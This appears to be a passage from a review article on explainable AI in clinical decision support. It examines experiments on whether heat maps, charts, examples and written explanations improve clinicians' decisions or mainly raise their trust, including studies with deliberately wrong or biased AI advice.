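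Proxies who only imagine a diagnosis are also imperfect substitutes for patients. They may find an explanation interesting, but a patient who has just been diagnosed may be frightened and want mostly to know what happens next.

### What people say and what they do

Preferences matter because they affect whether people accept a system. Patients can refuse AI-supported care, and clinicians can ignore an alert, as the Copenhagen dispatchers did. If patients want a doctor to verify results, a hospital has a good reason to arrange this and tell them, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Interviews also reveal practical faults, such as missing normal ranges, that a technical test would not.

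Interviews and scenario studies are much weaker evidence of how people will behave than of what they say they need. Few people would tell an interviewer that they don't care about explanations. Zhu used scenarios partly because participants who have to choose between concrete labels are less likely to give the answer that sounds responsible. But the watches were imaginary, so the participants' choices had no consequences, such as having to live with a false alarm. The HIV clinician who expects to open explanations only after a disagreement may be right, but a hospital could find out more reliably by counting how often clinicians click on them.

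People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In one experiment, intensive-care doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not track its influence on what they prescribed. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had done on similar earlier cases, but not when told its overall accuracy. The information about similar cases was especially helpful when the AI was confident but wrong, yet participants who received it did not report understanding the system any better.

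The clinicians in 2019 asked where a model was likely to fail, and the information that helped is close to that. But a developer who chose between the five displays by asking people how well they understood the system would have had no reason to pick the one with this information.

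## Experiments that add an explanation to an AI prediction

Researchers can record what people decide instead of asking them whether an explanation helped. In these experiments, clinicians diagnosed, estimated or prescribed with AI advice that sometimes came with an explanation. The advice usually changed their decisions a good deal, and adding an explanation usually had little further effect, though clinicians often felt more confident when they had one.

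### Why the comparison should be with plain AI advice

Suppose a company gives some doctors an AI prediction with an explanation, gives other doctors no AI, and finds that the first group makes fewer mistakes. The prediction alone might have produced the whole improvement. To find out what the explanation contributed, researchers have to compare doctors who see it with doctors who see only the prediction. Two experiments measured all three conditions:

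| | No AI | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma diagnosis, balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Age of a fetus, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

AI advice with an explanation raised accuracy by 7 percentage points in the first experiment and cut the error by 9.2 days in the second, compared with no AI. The explanation contributed only 0.9 points and 1.4 days of these improvements. Neither contribution was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it.

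The order of the conditions can also affect the results. If everyone works with plain advice first and explained advice later, some of the later improvement may come from practice or from seeing the same case again. Tiredness could instead make later performance worse. Researchers can control for these effects by randomising the order or using separate groups, but both experiments in the table gave everyone the conditions in the same order.

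### Two experiments on melanoma

In the first experiment in the table, 116 clinicians had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a clinician identifies correctly.

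The explanations were closer to a dermatologist's reasoning than most AI explanations are. Fourteen dermatologists had marked diagnostic features in 3,611 images, and the model learned to find the same features. It diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two features typical of melanoma. The screen showed the model's confidence, the name of each feature and its outline on the photograph, so a clinician didn't have to guess what the model had found in a highlighted area.

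Adding explanations to the AI's advice hardly changed clinicians' accuracy. With plain advice, 77 of 109 clinicians did better than they had done alone, and 31 did worse. With explanations, 52 of 116 improved further, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the system's decisions rose by about 18%.

Clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often when it explained its diagnoses, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 67.9%, although that increase could be due to chance. It should have fallen if the explanations had helped clinicians tell good advice from bad. Experiments with planted errors test this more directly.

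The model's stated confidence didn't affect clinicians' trust either. They rated their trust at 6.95 out of 10 when the model was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain. Yet clinicians in Tonekaboni's 2019 interviews had asked to know how certain a model was about each patient.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment by the same research group, found a gain in accuracy. 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, with AI advice but no explanations. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images in the same order with explanations added. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist over the 16 images. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and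 22 stayed the same.

The researchers suggest several reasons why they found a gain this time. Participants in the first experiment also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image, which may have distracted them. The new model was more accurate on test images (86.5%, compared with 81%), and it showed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the old one showed every feature it detected. Showing less seems worth trying in other systems. The model's higher accuracy explains the gain less directly, since the same model gave the advice in both halves of the experiment, but any increase in agreement with the model helps more when the model is right more often.

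The later experiment has a more basic problem, because no dermatologist saw plain advice twice. Some might have done better the second time without any explanation. The researchers cite evidence that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, which makes memory a less likely cause, though that evidence comes from radiology. The dermatologists had also had practice with the task, and they may have been more careful in one phase than in the other. The gain is therefore weak evidence that explanations help a little. It doesn't really conflict with the earlier result, which was also a small improvement.

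The later experiment also tracked where dermatologists looked, using webcams for most of them and a dedicated device for 25. Their eyes rested on more points when they disagreed with the system. With plain advice, the average was 14.2 points when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. This fits the HIV clinician's prediction about opening explanations mainly after a disagreement. But eye tracking can't show why someone looks at a place, so the dermatologists may have been re-examining the mole rather than the model's reasons for its diagnosis.

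### Averages that hide individual differences

The fetal age experiment by Nicolson and colleagues had only ten participants, nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics. Each estimated the age of the fetus in 65 ultrasound images at every stage. The explanations compared parts of the image with stored examples. When they were added, the weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was significant.

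The explanations cut the average error by 1.4 days. With ten participants and the test the researchers used, the reduction would have had to be roughly five days to count as statistically significant, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a useful one.

The participants also responded very differently to the explanations. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it on every image in both stages. Agreeing with the model generally helped, because its own average error was 9.4 days, compared with 14.3 days for participants who had its help.

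Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their age, experience and opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved, but a hospital can't use that to decide in advance who should see explanations. The correlation is also based on only ten people and could easily disappear in a larger group.

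Confidence rose slightly with explanations, as in the melanoma experiment, but trust if anything fell. By the end of the study, participants were less comfortable with using such an algorithm in their own practice (3.5 on a five-point scale, down from 4.3). Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the stored examples didn't match how some participants judged age by eye. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally take measurements and are not trained to estimate age by looking.

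### Doses and survival estimates

Unlike diagnoses, many treatment decisions have no right answer that researchers can look up, so experiments on them can measure only how far advice changes what people choose. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In some cases they saw only the patient's data, and in others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose recommended by an AI, or the AI's dose with a chart of the inputs that mattered most.

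AI advice without an explanation moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose without advice, and advice with an explanation moved it by 85. Both kinds of advice moved the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Adding an explanation therefore had no detectable effect on the doses. Doctors also spent about the same time on each case with or without it.

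Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. The fetal age study suggests that opinions of explanations do matter, but it compared them with the change in people's errors, not with how closely people followed the advice. A doctor might find an explanation useful because it showed her that the advice was wrong. Some of Nagendran's participants said that the factors in the chart made no physiological sense, which would be a good reason to ignore it.

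*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. In the study, 32 physicians in Vienna estimated the chances of survival of 59 critically ill patients, first alone and then with a computer's estimate. The physicians believed that two independent AI systems were advising them, but both gave the same number for the same patient, and only one added a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced the estimate. Some of the factors were fictional, and the researchers had generated all the values in the chart at random.

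The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, which is not a significant difference. In about 30% of cases the physicians didn't change their estimates at all, and in the rest they typically moved them halfway towards the advice. But when Laxar and colleagues later asked how much the physicians had trusted each system, the median answer was 7 out of 10 for the system with the chart and 4 for the one without it.

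A chart of random values, which contained no information about the advice, seems to have made the system look more trustworthy. A vendor who measured only trust would have concluded that the chart improved the product. The size of the difference in trust is uncertain, because the physicians gave their ratings at least seven months after the experiment and some no longer remembered the systems well enough to answer. The experiment also can't show what a good explanation would have done. Some physicians questioned the factors in the chart and may have given the advice less weight as a result.

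### Charts, examples and text

Some kinds of explanation may work better than others, even if adding one makes little difference on average. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds with 121 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. The clinicians judged from a description and a smartphone photograph whether a patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection that doctors treat with antibiotics.

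Everyone first worked through four cases with the Centor score, an established rule that estimates the risk of strep from age and symptoms. For the next four cases, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version of a mock-up AI system, whose answers the researchers had written. One version gave figures for the AI's general performance. Another had a bar chart showing how much each feature, such as pus or enlarged tonsils, contributed to the prediction. The last showed similar throats and some with the opposite diagnosis.

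| | Centor score | AI with performance figures | AI with feature chart | AI with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep cases identified (sensitivity) | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Cases without strep identified (specificity) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Cases without strep referred for a test | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The increase in sensitivity from 0.10 to about 0.6 provides little evidence about the effect of explanations. For patients who had strep, the Centor score gave a probability of only 11% to 17%, so anyone who took it at face value would have answered no, whereas the AI labelled the case positive.

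No group saw the AI's answer by itself. The version with performance figures comes closest, because the figures describe the system in general and don't explain a particular answer. Participants given the feature chart or the examples did not identify more strep cases than those given the performance figures. Participants given examples were better than those given the feature chart at identifying patients without strep, the only significant difference in accuracy among the three versions. Each participant saw just two patients with strep and two without in the AI part, so the individual scores are very rough.

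The AI's answers were also correct in every case, so participants who diagnosed strep in a healthy patient were rejecting good advice. People with the feature chart did this about a third of the time. Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment can't show whether examples help people judge advice or just encourage them to accept it. There is some reason to suspect that they just encourage acceptance, because examples lowered resistance to wrong advice in the 2024 experiment on explanation style.

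Participants trusted the AI a little less than the Centor score, even though they agreed with the AI far more often. They also referred more patients without strep for a test, most clearly when they had the performance figures or the feature chart. These extra referrals matter in remote care because the system is partly meant to save patients a trip.

Written explanations may influence clinicians more than charts do. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after receiving AI advice, which was a result alone, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with a clinical explanation. They considered six written cases for each type of advice. The clinicians accepted advice most readily when it included a clinical explanation.

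This result is one of the clearer signs that an explanation can change what clinicians do, because the study included the right comparison, a condition that gave only the AI's prediction. But acceptance measures whether clinicians moved towards the advice, not whether the advice was good. An explanation in familiar clinical terms may persuade a surgeon because it contains something she can use, or because it sounds like something a colleague would say. The clinicians in Pavia preferred SHAP to two other explanations, but neither of those was a plain clinical text, so their preference doesn't contradict this result.

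Part of the advantage may come from the use of words. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another feature attribution method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether the explanation was text or a chart, and they concluded that format often matters more than content. They measured opinions, not medical decisions. If the same holds for decisions, comparing a SHAP chart with a written explanation partly tests whether doctors prefer text to charts. A developer could check this by also testing SHAP values written as sentences.

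### Marks on the image

On a scan, an explanation can show the doctor where to look. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) studied 222 physicians, who were radiologists or specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each reviewed eight chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, and the analysis covered six of these. For some X-rays, marks on the image showed where the suspected condition was visible. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the advice to an AI or an experienced radiologist.

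The marks raised the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.66%, which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists gained 3.41%, which was not significant. The two gains are fairly close, so these results don't show that marks help only non-radiologists. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help radiologists considerably as well.

This kind of explanation comes close to what Fok and Weld recommend, because a doctor can look at the marked spot and decide for herself. However, all the advice was correct, and the marks were in the right place. Saporta and colleagues found that the most popular heat maps often miss the place radiologists would mark, so a real system might help less than this one or even send a doctor to the wrong part of the lung. The label on the advice also seemed to matter, as non-radiologists were 4.22% more accurate when told it came from an AI than when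 told it came from a radiologist. That difference was not significant, but it is not much smaller than the effect of the marks.

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, added information to breast cancer advice in steps. Their 28 clinicians first judged ten images of breast tissue without AI. They then judged further sets of ten, with more information each time:

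1. the AI's diagnosis of healthy tissue, benign tumour or malignant tumour;
2. a probability for each diagnosis;
3. the estimated position of the tumour;
4. separate outlines for the areas where the AI was more and less sure of the tumour.

More information did not always improve diagnosis or trust. Only the last two steps resemble the marks in Gaube's experiment, since a probability gives the model's confidence but not the reasons for its prediction. Everyone went through the steps in the same order, so practice may have made the later ones look better than they were, or fatigue may have made them look worse. The model was right about 81% of the time, and outlines that help when they mark a real tumour may do harm when the model is wrong and they mark a harmless shadow.

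### Facts about the model's training and testing

Babic and colleagues would rather tell doctors how well a model has performed than explain its predictions, and clinicians often ask for this performance data. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested whether clinicians use it. In the study, 32 physicians chose between two treatments, called "red" and "blue", for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

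The physicians first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, which always favoured red. They then saw a model's predictions for the individual patient and could change their choice. After that, they read whether the model had been trained on data from similar patients and how it had performed on outside data, and could change their choice again.

Most physicians followed the model when it contradicted the trial. For one patient, the model predicted no benefit from red, and 21 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. For another, it predicted both no benefit and worse side effects from red, and 28 switched. Hussain and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias. A doctor could reasonably prefer a prediction about her own patient to a trial average, but the physicians had no information yet about whether the model was any good.

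The details that followed had mixed effects. In one case, 23 physicians switched to blue before they learned that the model had not been trained on similar patients. Only three then changed their choice again, though the group became less confident. Staying with blue was not clearly a mistake, because the trial had also excluded such patients and was an equally poor guide. In another case of this type, nine physicians changed their choice after reading about the training data.

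The physicians rated the model as more reliable after reading about its quality, but most could not describe how it had been validated. This is a problem for replacing explanations with labels and test results, because such information can reassure a doctor who hasn't understood it, much as Laxar's random chart apparently did. Many of these physicians may have lacked the background to judge the information. Half were still training in general internal medicine, and on average the group rated its comfort with machine learning at 2.2 out of 5. A hospital committee with a statistician would probably make better use of the same information.

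### Whether experience makes a difference

The experiments don't support a general rule that less experienced clinicians need explanations more, although developers often assume this, as Rahman and colleagues expected of junior staff in intensive care. In the first melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the clinicians most experienced in examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely did such examinations were the most accurate group with plain advice, and their accuracy fell the most when they received explanations. The later melanoma experiment found no relationship with experience, but it measured experience by years in dermatology, not by how often clinicians used the technique.

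Among the X-ray readers, the non-radiologists seemed to gain more than the radiologists. But Nagendran and colleagues found no link between doctors' experience and how closely they followed the AI's doses. Laxar and colleagues found no significant difference in weight of advice between residents and fully qualified physicians. In the breast cancer experiment, performance did not depend on experience either.

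The melanoma and X-ray results may be compatible, because the explanations required different knowledge. An explanation that names "pseudopods" at the edge of a mole is useful only to someone who knows what they look like and why they matter. A mark on an X-ray requires less knowledge, and it is most useful to a doctor who would not have looked there. If this is right, developers should check whether the intended users can understand the explanation and whether it shows them anything they would have missed. Developers can't determine either from users' years of experience alone. None of the experiments described here compared the two kinds of explanation in the same group of clinicians.

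### What the reviews add

Gambetti and colleagues classified the 31 human evaluations in their review by explanation method, study design and barriers to adoption, rather than combining the results to estimate an average effect on decisions. They describe the typical evaluation as a small study with clinicians, and conclude that researchers assess the effectiveness of explanations inconsistently.

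Even the results of the experiments above would be difficult to average, because their outcomes include correct diagnoses, days of error, millilitres of fluid and movement towards advice. Some of these outcomes measure how good the decisions were, while others measure only how much the advice influenced them. A reviewer would also have to exclude every study that compared explained advice with no AI at all. The strep experiment tested three kinds of explanation but did not include advice without an explanation.

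Other reviews, like the one by Tun and colleagues, mainly report what clinicians say. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a scoping review, collected health professionals' views of AI advice that comes with an explanation. In two of its studies, participants wanted to understand the output and had no interest in the model itself. Participants in several studies worried that systems that give explanations would encourage over-reliance and weaken critical thinking, and one feared that novices would follow on-screen recommendations automatically. These concerns are reasonable, but a review of opinions can't show how often these problems occur.

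One meta-analysis, covering many kinds of task and not just medicine, separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people performed better with explained AI advice than without AI, but found no effect from adding explanations to the AI's predictions. The results that Fok and Weld collected are similar, except for those with checkable explanations.

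Small studies can miss a real effect, so finding no effect in one doesn't show that there is none. An experiment in which each clinician works under both conditions would need about 95 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain as large as the one measured in the second melanoma experiment. The fetal age study had ten participants, the breast cancer study had 28, and the survival study had 32.

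## Experiments in which the AI advice is wrong

An explanation that makes right advice slightly more useful could also make wrong advice more convincing. The strep and X-ray experiments could not show whether this happens, because all their advice was correct. Other researchers deliberately write some wrong advice, or train a model to make a particular mistake, and compare clinicians who see the advice with an explanation to clinicians who see it alone. If explanations expose errors, clinicians who see them should reject more of the wrong advice and still accept the right advice.

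The experiments also have to include correct advice, because if every recommendation were wrong, an explanation that merely made people distrust the AI would look like a success.

### How far wrong advice misleads clinicians

Even specialists follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the product some credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

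| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm from the wrong ones, because it partly reflects how much the right ones helped. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong grade more than half the time.

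Scepticism about AI doesn't seem to protect doctors from wrong advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), an earlier experiment by Gaube's group, radiologists and specialists in internal or emergency medicine received written advice on chest X-rays, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Participants rated the quality of the advice and then made a diagnosis, as the researchers describe in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*. Radiologists rated advice lower when it had the AI label, but wrong advice made participants' diagnoses significantly worse whichever label it had. The radiologists' diagnoses showed little sign of the wariness about AI that a questionnaire would have found.

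### Heat maps that showed a model's bias

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested whether explanations can help clinicians recognize a faulty model. The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read up to nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were present.

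According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, to measure their accuracy on their own. The next six cases came with AI predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the AI predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

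In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older. Its heat map highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as the low bone density common at that age. A clinician who understood the map could have seen that the model was not basing its rating on the lungs.

| | Accuracy | Change from no AI (percentage points) |
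|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, prediction alone | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction alone | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased model worsened clinicians' diagnoses mainly by lowering specificity, meaning they more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice the obviously misplaced heat maps, but that the maps had "seemingly no effect" on over-reliance.

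With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't. Healthcare Dive correctly reported this difference as nonsignificant, and the 95% confidence interval in the JAMA paper runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The heat maps could therefore have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered nearly two thirds of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model. A full recovery is very unlikely, but the results are too imprecise to show whether the heat maps were useless or moderately useful.

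Comparing how much the heat maps helped with each model supports Jabbour's reading better. If the heat maps had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased model than with the standard one. They added 2.3 points with the biased model and 1.5 with the standard one, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

The participants were also not the clinicians best placed to read these maps, because they treat patients on hospital wards and don't specialise in interpreting X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. To catch the error, a clinician had to recognise that the map highlighted bone, infer that the model was responding to age, and discount its prediction. With only three biased cases each, participants had little chance to notice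 a pattern. A doctor who used the same model for a month might realise, even without a heat map, that it predicted pneumonia in nearly everyone over 80.

### Other explanations of wrong advice

Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave 220 clinicians written cases of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant. Some cases came with a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation, and some of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if it agreed with a panel of specialists in psychiatric drugs.

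Recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices overall. Compared with no advice, wrong recommendations significantly lowered accuracy when they came with an explanation that gave limited but easily understood information. Nagendran and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations did not protect clinicians from bad advice. The study is weaker evidence that simple explanations are worse than other kinds, because the drop in accuracy can be significant for one kind and not quite significant for another even when the two drops are similar in size.

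*Care to Explain?* (Prinster and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. One group's explanations marked the area of the X-ray that supported the advice, and the other group's showed a typical image from an earlier case for comparison. The researchers call these local and global explanations, although the comparison image doesn't describe the whole model.

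| Physicians' accuracy | Marked area (local) | Comparison image (global) |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Marked areas clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was very low with both kinds of explanation, and the small difference between them is no reason to prefer comparison images. Nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation made wrong advice more or less harmful.

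Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly physicians decided to agree or disagree with the advice, which they call simple trust. Physicians agreed faster when the advice came with a marked area, whether the advice was right or wrong. Agreeing faster saves time when the advice is right, but leaves less opportunity to catch the mistake when it is wrong. The physicians seemed unaware of this effect, since they rated both kinds of explanation as about equally useful.

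An explanation of one image can also expose only some kinds of error. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, the display let radiologists verify individual lesions but didn't let them evaluate how the software classified the cancer overall. Similarly, Jabbour's biased models applied a bad rule to every patient, but each clinician could see only its result for the patient on the screen.

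Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps helped radiologists tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. The radiologists, who were looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays, were also 4.7 percentage points more accurate with a heat map than with the prediction alone. The result may differ from Jabbour's largely because of the task. A radiologist can check the highlighted spot for a lesion, but no single spot on an X-ray shows whether a patient's breathing trouble comes from pneumonia or heart failure. Senoner's participants were also specialists in reading the images, which may help explain the difference.

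*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. In two of the studies that measured attitudes, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice.

### When doctors ignore right advice

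Doctors can also make mistakes by rejecting correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. For each of 24 lesions, the dermatologists placed a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign", then saw the AI's rating and could adjust their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate but not which five of its ratings were wrong. The AI gave no explanations, so the study shows how doctors respond to advice alone.

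The dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when the AI's advice about a lesion was right and fell by 7 when it was wrong. The overall gain was about 1 point, even though the advice was right nearly four times as often as it was wrong. At these rates, an AI that was right less than about 70% of the time would have made the dermatologists less accurate.

RAIR was 10% and RSR was 86%. The counts behind them are more revealing:

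| Dermatologist and AI disagreed at first | Cases | Dermatologist's answer changed to match the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, dermatologist wrong | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| AI wrong, dermatologist right | 569 | 82 (14%) |

When they disagreed with the AI, the dermatologists followed its advice slightly more often if the advice was wrong. The scoring may explain this, because any position near the middle of the slider counted as wrong. A dermatologist who became a little less sure that a mole was benign could therefore lose a right answer without really changing her mind. The weight of advice, which has no such cut-off, was higher for right advice, but only very slightly, so these dermatologists could barely tell good advice from bad.

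In this study, the dermatologists kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 82 times. A brain-scan experiment that included explanations also found that ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, first described the experiment, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. The 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the image.

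Annotations made participants less likely to ignore correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding. In *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, Yesil (2026) reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to 88%. The increase in odds includes the effect of the prediction, so it overstates what the annotations contributed. Participants read scans only about two seconds faster with the annotated advice, which was not a significant saving.

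The finding that under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance depends partly on how often the AI was right. Its advice was correct on 40 of the 50 scans and wrong on 10. A reader who rejected 10% of the correct advice and accepted 30% of the wrong advice would make four errors from under-reliance and three from over-reliance, even though each piece of wrong advice would be three times as likely to lead to an error as each piece of correct advice.

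According to Yesil, under-reliance meant any final decision that contradicted correct advice, so the count includes mistakes the doctor would have made without AI. Those mistakes leave patients no worse off than they would have been without it.

Errors can also make clinicians rely on AI too little. In some of the 57 studies covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw a system make a mistake, even when it was performing about as well as expected. An explanation that made every error obvious could have the same effect.

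### Why errors get through

A wrong recommendation often comes with an explanation that looks reasonable, like the heat maps for false alarms that Chapagai and colleagues examined. The advice may also change what the doctor sees. *Do as AI say* suggests that doctors anchor on a proposed diagnosis and then look for features that fit it. If the software proposes pneumonia and highlights the lower left lung, a doctor will look there for signs of pneumonia and may accept a faint shadow as confirmation.

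In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed autism correctly in 62.5% of cases when the software suggested the right diagnosis and in 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to be more confident when they had the software, but their confidence was not related to whether the software was right, so they could not use it to tell when the advice was wrong.

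Checking an explanation also takes time. Regulators commonly rely on clinicians to catch AI errors, but a 2026 article in BMJ Future Health objects that this adds a task for people already short of time and attention. Maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Participants followed a wrong AI less often when its explanation was easy to check, and when a correct answer paid more.

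Doctors may not turn to the explanation even when they suspect a problem. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 19 intensive-care physicians examined mannequins that stood in for patients with sepsis. They prescribed fluid and a vasopressor before and after seeing an AI recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. They looked at unsafe recommendations longer than at safe ones, but spent no more time looking at the explanations. Perhaps they already knew enough about sepsis to recognise a dangerous dose without the explanation.

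In other cases, the doctor has no independent way to check the advice. In Küper's study, dermatologists working alone were right on 63% of the lesions, and the AI was right on 79%, so a dermatologist who disagreed with the AI had no strong reason to think she was right. Telling her to be more critical would make her reject correct advice too. She needs evidence about the lesion that doesn't come from the AI's explanation, such as a biopsy or a colleague's opinion.

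Social pressure may add to the problem. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a concern that doctors treat AI as an authority because of the amount of data behind it, and feel compelled to follow it. They may also have a legal motive to follow it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that a doctor who rejects an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, a doctor who doubts the advice may find it safer to follow it, even when an explanation clearly shows her the software's weaknesses.

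### Deciding before seeing the advice

A simple remedy for anchoring is to make clinicians record their own judgment first. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read animal X-rays and saw the AI's findings either from the start or only after giving a provisional reading. Those who gave a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They took no longer, despite the extra step.

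This makes doctors rely less on the AI but no better at telling right advice from wrong. It would help when the AI is often wrong or doctors accept nearly all its advice, and do harm when ignoring right advice is the bigger problem. Order can also matter for explanations. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that people in a 2026 study of skin disease relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

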